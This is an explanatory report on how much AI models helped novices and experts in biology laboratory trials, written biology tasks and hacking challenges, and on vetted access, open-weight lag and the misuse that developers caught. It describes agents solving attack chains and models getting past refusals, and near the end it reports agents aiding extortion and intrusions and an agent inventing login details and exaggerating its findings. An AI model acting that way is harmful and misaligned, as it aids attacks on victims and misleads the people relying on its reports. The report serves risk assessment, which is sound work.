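The researchers had expected the task to be much easier. Before the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. At the success rates they found, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling in success. METR reports a cost of $1.9 million for 153 participants, so the larger trial would cost more than $6 million if costs rose in proportion.

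The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't triple novices' chances of completing the sequence, but it is compatible with AI doubling those chances or lowering them. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

If the concern is that a chatbot can turn almost anyone into a competent virologist, the trial is strong evidence that chatbots couldn't do so in 2025, since about 95% of the people with AI failed, even with a free laboratory and no filters. Someone worried about many people each having a small chance of success should be less reassured, because doubling that chance would double the expected number of successes.

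The conditions of the trial also differed from those a real attacker would face. Active Site made the work easier than a real attacker's by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks and not asking anyone to join them into one continuous project. On the other hand, the participants couldn't study between sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

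### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

Many people attributed the result to *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. On this view, the models gave good advice but novices lacked the skill to follow it, so better models might not help much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested this explanation by going through the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on assembling DNA, the only task on which the AI group did worse. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and a suitable way of joining them, which needed no manual skill.

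Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces the 60 AI users who requested materials had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used a wrong combination and another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right.

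The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32%, well above the control group's 18%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, a large part of the failure came from the models, and developers can correct that part without training anyone in laboratory work.

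Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. The newer models also handle vague or badly written questions, the kind novices tend to ask, much better than the mid-2025 models did. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

But models haven't mastered this kind of planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), published in October, tests how well models plan complete pieces of DNA work. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the tasks that required a full written procedure. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once. That would be very useful to a specialist, who could pick out the good plan, but a novice might not know which of the ten to follow. The failures were often near misses, with errors that an experienced biologist would routinely check for, and rarely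 came from a lack of basic knowledge.

These findings are compatible because Active Site's task was simpler than real work of this kind and came with a list of possible parts. A 2026 model might help a novice complete that task and still fail to plan a whole project correctly.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments and companies shouldn't rely on people's inexperience for protection. Results from Active Site's control group give this some support. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, yet 55% of the novices managed it with neither a teacher nor AI. However, only 12% of the same group succeeded in producing the virus. The protection that inexperience gives varies a great deal between tasks, and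 experts have not been very good at guessing which tasks are hard.

### Larger gains on written tasks

Trials of computer-based work have found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and from SecureBio. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

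In the study, ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically completed one long task each, either with AI or without.

The alternating design is sensible because it compares people with themselves. But the results for six of the eight problem sets come from ten people, some of whom may have been unusually good or bad at using AI. Hundreds of answers from ten people are weaker evidence about novices in general than one answer each from hundreds of people would be.

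The meaning of the 4.16 figure is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe a gain of about fourfold as the largest for any single set of questions, and an average shouldn't exceed the largest value in it. The overall figure may be a ratio of odds, in which case the success rate itself rose by a smaller factor, though the gain was large either way.

Four of the problem sets had scores from experts who hadn't used AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, though, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of ability. They do show that a patient novice with AI can answer questions that few people could answer before.

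The models often scored higher alone than the novices did while using them, even though the models helped the novices a great deal. On questions like these, a user who copied the model's answer would often have done better than one who tried to improve on it. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in their medical trial, but there the models gave people no uplift.

The models' safeguards made little difference. Participants used a range of commercial models, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information with both legitimate and harmful uses.

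AISI's trends report describes a similar result from a single written task, in which people without a scientific background were asked to write a laboratory procedure for recreating a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure, compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A procedure counted as feasible if it scored at least 5 out of 10 on a marking scheme, which meant it wasn't missing anything essential. AISI had some procedures carried out in a laboratory to check that the scheme was sound.

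Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as AI making success almost five times more likely, which misreads an odds ratio. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

Transformer also reported that AISI's internal studies had found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This may well be true, but it isn't yet evidence of uplift, because AISI's trends report gives no success rate for a comparison group in the laboratory, and some of Active Site's novices completed all three core tasks without AI. AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of its laboratory results, but by 25 November 2026 no title on the blog where it announces its work had mentioned a laboratory trial with human participants.

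### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Better models don't explain the written trials' different results, because Active Site's participants could use all three models that Zhang and colleagues' participants had (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4). Safeguards can't explain the difference either, since Active Site had the filters switched off, which should have made it easier for its participants to get help. Both trials also studied novices.

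A model can supply the whole answer to a written question, but in the laboratory the user has to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something looks wrong and describe it to the model. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, fits this pattern. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard piece of genetic engineering, some with OpenAI's o1 and the rest with only the internet. Wrong advice from the model sometimes held people up. The AI group still did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with ten participants only a very large effect would have been.

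Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 10% to 42%, and 15% of those with a workable plan can carry it out. The share who complete the whole task then rises from 1.5% to 6.3%. That is still a 4.2-fold increase, but it is less than 5 percentage points, down from 32. A trial with 76 people in each group would be expected to produce about one success without AI and five with it, too small a difference to be statistically significant. A laboratory trial can therefore miss a large effect on planning.

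This can't be the whole explanation, because Active Site's results make a fourfold increase in completing the core sequence unlikely. Time may also be a factor. Over eight weeks, with unlimited attempts, people in the control group could search for instructions, watch videos and learn from their mistakes. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the control group to request the right ones. AI may mostly save novices time on work they could eventually do without it. That would still matter outside the laboratory, where slow progress could lead an attacker to give up.

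Test scores predicted the written results much better than the laboratory results. Models from the generation that beat most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test gave novices a large advantage on similar questions, but no clear advantage in completing the core laboratory sequence. An assessor can reasonably treat a high score on a written test as a warning about written tasks, such as planning and troubleshooting, but the score alone isn't enough to estimate how many more people would succeed at laboratory work with the model's help.

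The difference extends beyond novices. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Trials with experts

Most of these trials studied novices, who far outnumber trained biologists but would need much more help to become dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields might use it to fill gaps in their knowledge.

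OpenAI's 2024 trial pointed in this direction, since the experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students', though neither gain was significant. Another small study, run in 2025 by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, pointed the other way. He asked people with graduate training in biology to assess a threat that was new to them. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models' false claims misled them, though this difference wasn't significant either. But general training in biology evidently doesn't protect people from bad advice on a subject they don't know.

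The most informative results come from Anthropic, which includes trials in its *system cards*, the documents it publishes about new models. Its early trials with novices were small. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. But in the trial Anthropic described in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

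Later cards report trials with people who have doctorates in biology. On a written task about reconstructing a virus, experts using Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 experts planned a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, and those with only the internet earned 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

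The average mark can rise without any increase in danger. If one serious mistake is enough to make a plan fail, experts could cut the serious mistakes in a plan from five to two and earn much better marks, but the plan would still fail. The next improvement might then matter far more, because it could remove the last mistakes. This is a reason to report how many serious mistakes remain in each plan, as well as the average mark.

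These cards come from a company that is assessing its own products and has an interest in the result. But the company reported that its models do increase what experts can do, which isn't what one would expect from a developer trying to play down a risk. Other developers publish results less consistently. When Meta released Llama 4, an open-weight model, it mentioned a trial with novices but gave no results.

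### What agents change in biology

People mainly used AI as an adviser in all these trials, except in some of Zhang and colleagues' programming tasks. Agents can now do some of the work directly. Researchers use specialised AI models to design and analyse biological molecules, and running these models has often required both programming skill and knowledge of biology. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that agents can increasingly carry out some of these design procedures by themselves.

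This could let more people use such software. The agent supplies much of the dexterity, one of Davis and Chouinard's conditions, that the user lacked. Agents could also help experts test and improve far more designs than before. GovAI calls this second effect raising the ceiling, and a trial with novices can't detect it.

Developers of powerful biological tools can restrict who has access to them, but this safeguard is weaker if an agent can rebuild a tool from its published description. In October 2026, AISI tested whether leading coding agents could do this.

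A design still has to be physically made. In some early projects, AI chooses the experiments and people carry them out. GovAI expects that machines may eventually do the laboratory work too, so that a model could learn from the results and adjust its next experiment. If that happens, a novice's lack of laboratory skill will stop being an obstacle, and results from trials like Active Site's will no longer apply to anyone who can get access to such a laboratory.

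### The missing trials

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with experienced biologists, or one with models released in 2026. The newest models that participants in Active Site's trial used were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, during the trial's final weeks.

Repeating the trial with current models would be the most useful next step. If the AI group again did no better than the control group, the tacit-knowledge explanation would become much more convincing, because Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that the newer models avoid several of the old mistakes. If the AI group did much better, developers would learn that a model can become more dangerous to release even if novices' manual skills stay the same. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study and that the method could be extended to people with other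 skill levels, such as PhD students.

Until then, anyone deciding whether to release a model has to extrapolate from the 2025 result, and most of the reasons to doubt that result suggest that uplift is now greater. The models give better advice, people have had another year of practice with them, and agents can do some of the computer work. The 2025 result is therefore not evidence that a late-2026 model is safe. However, no trial has shown that the fourfold gain on written questions now applies in the laboratory, so it would be a mistake to assume that it does.

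## Trials in hacking, and what agents changed

Hacking happens almost entirely on a computer, so AI could in principle do the practical work as well as give advice. With a chatbot, the user still has to run each suggested command and report the result, but an agent does this itself. Two RAND studies used the same hacking challenges, first with people using chatbots and then with an agent, and got very different results.

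### People with chatbots

AISI commissioned the first study to find out how much AI helps attackers who aren't experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Some participants were novices, while others had technical backgrounds, in some cases in cybersecurity. Only half could use AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

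The participants attempted *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which players break into a practice system and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The challenges formed three attack chains, each running from the first steps to a complete attack.

AI's effect on whether people completed a whole chain was generally not statistically significant at any skill level, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

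The figures suggest that novices gain more, but chance could easily explain them. Suppose half the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' completion rates could then be as large as:

√[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 39] ≈ 0.113, or 11 percentage points

A measured gain of 18 points would have a 95% range from about −4 to 40. The 13-point difference between the novices' and technical participants' gains would be smaller than its standard error of about 16 points.

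### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making every step easier.

AI help at the start of a task can raise the completion rate by many more percentage points on an easy task than on a hard one. Suppose 40% of novices get through the opening questions without AI and 70% do so with it, but AI makes no difference afterwards. If half of those who get through go on to finish, the completion rate rises from 20% to 35%. On a harder task, where only one in a hundred of those who get through finishes, it rises from 0.4% to 0.7%, a difference that a trial of this size could not detect.

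A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), followed one of its two researchers, a computer science student, as she learned to hack with an agent-based tool. The tool lowered the initial barrier mainly by giving her an overview, a structure and guidance. One person's account of her own learning is very weak evidence of how much AI helps other people, but it fits RAND's explanation.

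Safeguards also hindered the AI users in RAND's trial. Half met refusals, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up messages. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, the models often discouraged participants without fully refusing them. The trial therefore measured models with at least some safeguards working, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial had the filters switched off. The same people might have achieved more with an open-weight model modified not to refuse.

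### The same challenges, with an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. People in the earlier trial had failed the harder challenges even with eight hours to work on them.

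The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and gave the agent little guidance, apart from occasionally stepping in when a program stopped responding.

RAND published the trial with chatbots on 28 May 2026 and the follow-up on 25 June. The follow-up describes what AI could do by April, so the trial's most reassuring result was already out of date for anyone with an agent when RAND published it.

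In the follow-up, RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, with no novices and no control group, so it was not another uplift trial. They inferred that novices could do the same, which is reasonable given how little the prompts required. A novice would still have to install the agent and notice when it was stuck. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may put some people off, but point out that a chatbot can help with that too.

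In at least one case, a model took advantage of progress that a different model had made on the same target. Organisations that only partly repair a system after an attack could be exposed in the same way. The reuse also means that some of the reported times and costs may be too low for an attack on a fresh target, so anyone repeating the study should reset every target between runs.

Some evidence suggests that real attackers can benefit in this way. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that an inexperienced attacker had used the two coding agents to breach 14 companies.

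### Was it the model or the product?

Between RAND's two studies, the models improved, an agent replaced the chatbots and researchers replaced the participants. The results can't show how much each change contributed. A trial could separate them by randomly assigning novices to five groups:

| | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Agent | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| No AI | Group 5 | Group 5 |

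Everyone would attack the same targets with the same time limit. Comparing the chatbot groups would show the effect of a better model when people do the work themselves, and comparing the two groups with the 2026 model would show the effect of switching to an agent. Researchers would repeat the trial with technical participants and run each agent without a user. If agents raise the share of novices who complete a hard chain from almost none to most, even 20 novices in each group would be enough to show it.

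Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, did part of this at a 24-hour university competition. Of the 95 competitors, 41 took part in the study and could use a chat assistant offering three Claude models. The researchers also gave the competition's 17 new challenges to four agents, running each agent with each of the same three models. The agents solved this many challenges:

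| Agent | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (built for research) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU agent (built for research) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| A company's own security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The Cybench agent solved one challenge with Haiku 3.5. Switching only to the company's agent, or only to Sonnet 4.5, raised this to three. Switching both raised it to twelve. Since the two changes added far more together than they did separately, there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between the model and the agent.

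RAND's results may have a similar explanation. If so, an assessor who tested the new model only in an old product, or the new product only with an old model, could have concluded that neither the new model nor the new product was very dangerous. Tang and colleagues used only 17 challenges and set a different spending limit for each model, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

The company's agent with Sonnet 4.5 would have come second in the competition, using about four hours of running time and about $95 in fees. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. The comparison somewhat overstates how well agents do, since it picks out the best of twelve combinations after the fact, and Cybench did badly with every model. But it shows that people with access to a capable model can get much less out of it than a good agent does.

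Records of 2,299 chat messages suggest why. Before the competition, many participants expected to work through problems with the AI, but they most often handed over the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the AI suggested a command, the typical user ran it and pasted back the result within 23 seconds. Users rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after reviewing them. Many users were mostly copying text between the AI and a computer, which an agent does faster.

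Inexperienced users also wrote poor prompts. Participants with little AI experience succeeded at 27% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 62% for those with more. Some novices kept asking for new answers until one looked right, which worked 13% of the time.

Experience with AI seemed to make up for some lack of hacking knowledge. Among people who knew little about hacking, 64% of those with plenty of AI experience achieved middling or high scores, while 85% of those without it solved at most one challenge. However, the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so it partly reflects practice at hacking challenges, which would help anyone.

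Results from another competition are consistent with this. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 teams working through chat solved an average of 2.7 out of 16 challenges. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined both methods averaged 7.7. But the teams chose their own methods, and those able to build an agent may already have been better programmers.

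### What a model's score says about its users

Agents make tests of the model alone more informative about what people can do. For example, suppose an attack takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. With suitable tools, the model would complete all ten without human help about 60% of the time.

With a chatbot, the user also has to describe the situation and carry out the advice correctly at every step. Suppose a novice manages this 80% of the time and an expert 98%. With an agent, the user has only two jobs, setting it up and explaining the goal, and does each of them with the same reliability. If every step is independent, the chances of completing the attack are:

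| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| With a chatbot | 6% | 49% |
| With an agent | 38% | 58% |

With the chatbot, the model's score of 60% overstates what the novice can do by 54 percentage points. With the agent, that gap falls to 22 points. The expert's lead over the novice also shrinks by more than half, so the user's skill matters less.

This helps to explain why RAND's trial found so little uplift from models that already did well in tests. It also means its results shouldn't reassure anyone about agents. In biology, by contrast, people still do most of the laboratory work by hand, so a model's score remains a much less reliable guide.

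However, the score is useful only if evaluators test the model in an agent at least as good as those available to users. Sonnet 4.5 solved three challenges in Cybench and eleven in Claude Code, so an evaluator who used only Cybench would have greatly underestimated what someone with Claude Code could do. The best test is therefore closer to testing the deployed system than to testing the model alone.

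Skilled people can still improve on an agent's work. The company that made the best agent in the study by Tang and colleagues went back to the five challenges the agent had failed and solved two of them with occasional human help. That would have been enough to win the competition. In one case, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a display, on a computer without one. A person with relevant experience told it to examine the program's code instead.

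A novice might not have known what to suggest. An agent's score may therefore be a good estimate of what a novice can achieve with it, but too low an estimate for an expert. Evaluators who care about skilled attackers should test experts working with agents as well as agents working alone.

Money can also replace some skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated networks with different computing budgets. Each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off within the budgets tested. A score from a test with $10 of computing could therefore understate what an attacker with $1,000 can do, even if the attacker knows nothing about hacking.

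### Do skilled hackers gain more?

RAND's estimates favour novices, but a larger study appeared to find the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covered a competition run by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. In November 2025, 120 teams using agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 challenges over three days.

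Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, but this headline figure is misleading about which teams AI helped most. The ratio was 2.84 among the top quarter of teams, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top twentieth. AI teams' relative advantage was therefore larger among weaker teams, which is consistent with RAND's estimates for novices.

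AI helped the best teams more than other teams only in speed. Among the top 5% of teams, those using AI solved challenges about four times faster than human-only teams, but IT Brief reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

One likely reason is that the best teams had few or no challenges left to solve. The top human-only team solved all 36, while the top AI team solved 32.

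Comparing completion times only among teams that succeed can also make AI seem to slow teams down when it actually helps them. Suppose a strong team solves a challenge in two hours without AI and a weak team never solves it. With AI, the strong team takes one hour and the weak team takes six. AI has helped both teams, but the average time among successful teams has risen from two hours to three and a half. RAND's estimates of speed have the same problem because they also cover only people who finished.

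The RAND study distinguished novices from people with technical backgrounds, while the Hack The Box study grouped teams by their ranking. A highly ranked AI team may have had an excellent agent and only moderately skilled members, so its speed doesn't show that skilled people gain more from AI.

Hack The Box got the 3.2 figure by calculating a ratio for each challenge and then averaging the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human teams solved. For example, if AI teams solved one challenge at a rate of 50%, compared with 25% for human teams, and another at 5%, compared with 1%, the average ratio would be 3.5. But the average AI team would solve only 2.1 times as many challenges as the average human team. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

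No one randomly assigned teams to use AI, so the teams with agents may have been more committed to begin with. The overall effect on speed is also unclear. Hack The Box says AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. The competition is reasonable evidence that teams with agents solved more challenges, but it can't show who gains most from AI.

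### Practice targets and real defenders

None of these studies shows how often an agent would succeed against a well-defended organisation. In July 2026, AISI noted that even its simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent attacking such a network can try hundreds of approaches without anyone interrupting it.

Some agents behave conspicuously. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that agents in a 2026 competition scanned systems automatically and submitted many wrong answers faster than a person could. Similar behaviour could alert a company's security team, but an attack that takes less than an hour may be over before anybody responds.

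Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents against people who can detect and stop them. Such tests would be much more expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were. An agent that fails against a bank's security team might still succeed against a small company with nobody watching its network.

Defenders can use the same technology. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes an exercise in which British government teams used AI to search public government code for weaknesses. The search produced 407 security findings, including flaws that could have exposed data or let attackers get past login checks. The government's account, *When AI leaves the lab*, says that how the teams used a model mattered more than which model they chose.

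The teams still needed people to check the results, because agents reported possible flaws far faster than anyone could confirm them. Defenders then have to repair the real flaws, ideally without disrupting the service, while an attacker may need only one that works. Sperisen and colleagues think novices may already be able to break into many systems that lack the latest security fixes. The added risk to those systems depends heavily on whether their owners install the fixes before someone uses an agent to attack them.

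## Access and misuse once systems are deployed

In an uplift trial, researchers give participants the AI, but people outside the trial have to find it, afford it and get past any checks on who may use it. If only fifty companies can use a model, it adds little to what the public can do, however high its test scores are.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between releasing a model, which makes it available, and making it accessible, so that people can actually use it. They divide access into three parts:

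- *Resourcing* is whether people can pay for the system and the computers it runs on.
- *Technical usability* is whether people can operate it. This depends on their skill, on whether there is a simple interface, and on rules about users' age or country.
- *Utility* is whether the system suits their purpose, for example whether it works in their language, accepts images or can write at length.

A model can be available without being very accessible. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running it privately took at least $200,000 worth of processors, plus servers. Renting the same model from a hosting company cost $16 per million tokens of output. A fraudster could therefore generate a thousand short emails for about $5, but the host could monitor the account and close it. In early 2025, running a model of that size unmonitored was expensive,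 although much smaller models already ran on personal computers.

Most of these conditions affect honest and malicious users alike. A simple interface, for example, helps both doctors and criminals who can't program. Solaiman and colleagues list such benefits and risks for each condition but don't estimate how large they are, and they deliberately leave out how well the model performs. Their framework complements tests of the model, because a user needs both a capable model and access to it. It also includes money as a condition, which Davis and Chouinard don't mention in their three.

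### Access for vetted users

Developers control much of the access people have to a model through the way they release it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. In 2026, developers increasingly gave different people different levels of access.

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had far exceeded AISI's trend for hacking, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150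 organisations from more than 15 countries.

Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. The same request can come from a defender checking a repair or from an attacker, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker would also block the defender. Limiting access to selected users avoids this problem but leaves out most of the people who need protection. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, but had given access to about 200. The repairs these organisations make do reach many others, because their software is widely used.

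OpenAI used identity checks to offer several levels of access at once. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three:

| Version | Intended users | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The public | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for defensive work, such as analysing malware |
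| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, including professionals who test systems by attacking them with permission | Fewest refusals, with stronger identity checks and account controls |

OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. A capability evaluation that got past the refusals should therefore give all three versions similar scores, although they let users do very different things.

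By November, vetted users also had a more capable model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks and was at first available only to a few approved customers. Researchers had used it to build working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Anthropic and Google also offer vetted defenders abilities that their public models may block.

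Vetting also has weaknesses. A company can verify a customer's identity but not the intentions of everyone who works for that customer, and a thief who takes over an approved account gets the same access as its owner. OpenAI therefore requires vetted users to use phishing-resistant logins. Solaiman and colleagues add that developers who select users by field of expertise may overlook people who would have made unexpected contributions.

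Access to a hosted model can also end suddenly. In mid-2026 the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned around the start of July. No government could suspend all access to an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

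### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting one model helps only until people can get something similar elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public, though with safeguards, within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. Both models far exceeded AISI's hacking trend.

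Open-weight models are a greater problem for this strategy, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a private copy. Researchers estimate how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding older closed models with similar scores. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months.

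The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. In May, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since the start of the year, using an index that combines many tests. But the estimate depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions. The four-month average therefore doesn't reliably show how long a restriction on hacking tools will last.

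If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by 6.5 months and AISI's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the best open-weight models can handle tasks about 40% as long as the best closed models can (1 ÷ 2^(6.5/4.7) ≈ 0.38). That gives vetted defenders a substantial lead, but only in the newest abilities, because anything a restricted model can do today will probably be available to everyone in about half a year.

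Whether this delay is useful depends on how quickly people repair their software. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw after one month, the software's maker takes two months to fix it, and open-weight models could find the same flaw after seven months. An owner who installs the fix within two months of its release is safe by month five, but one who takes a year is safe only at month 15, so for eight months anyone with an open-weight model could find the flaw and attack.

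A published fix can show attackers where a flaw was before users have installed the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per release. Finding flaws faster can therefore harm people who are slow to update. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

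Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. Half a year is long enough to protect most users of a browser that updates itself, but probably too short for a hospital that rarely updates its equipment. OpenAI similarly calls the present a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, meaning a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

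Some providers also have much stronger safeguards than others, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. Someone planning harm needs only one model that is capable enough for the task and poorly protected. A careful developer's restrictions therefore matter most for tasks that only the best models can do.

### Misuse that developers have caught

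Companies that host their own models can see some of what criminals do with them, and they publish cases in threat reports. The reports describe real offenders with real targets, whereas uplift trials have to use volunteers.

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. Another offender sold ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and seemed unable to build it without AI. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies, although some could not write basic code by themselves.

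In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The agent sometimes invented login details or exaggerated what it had found, so the attackers had to check its results.

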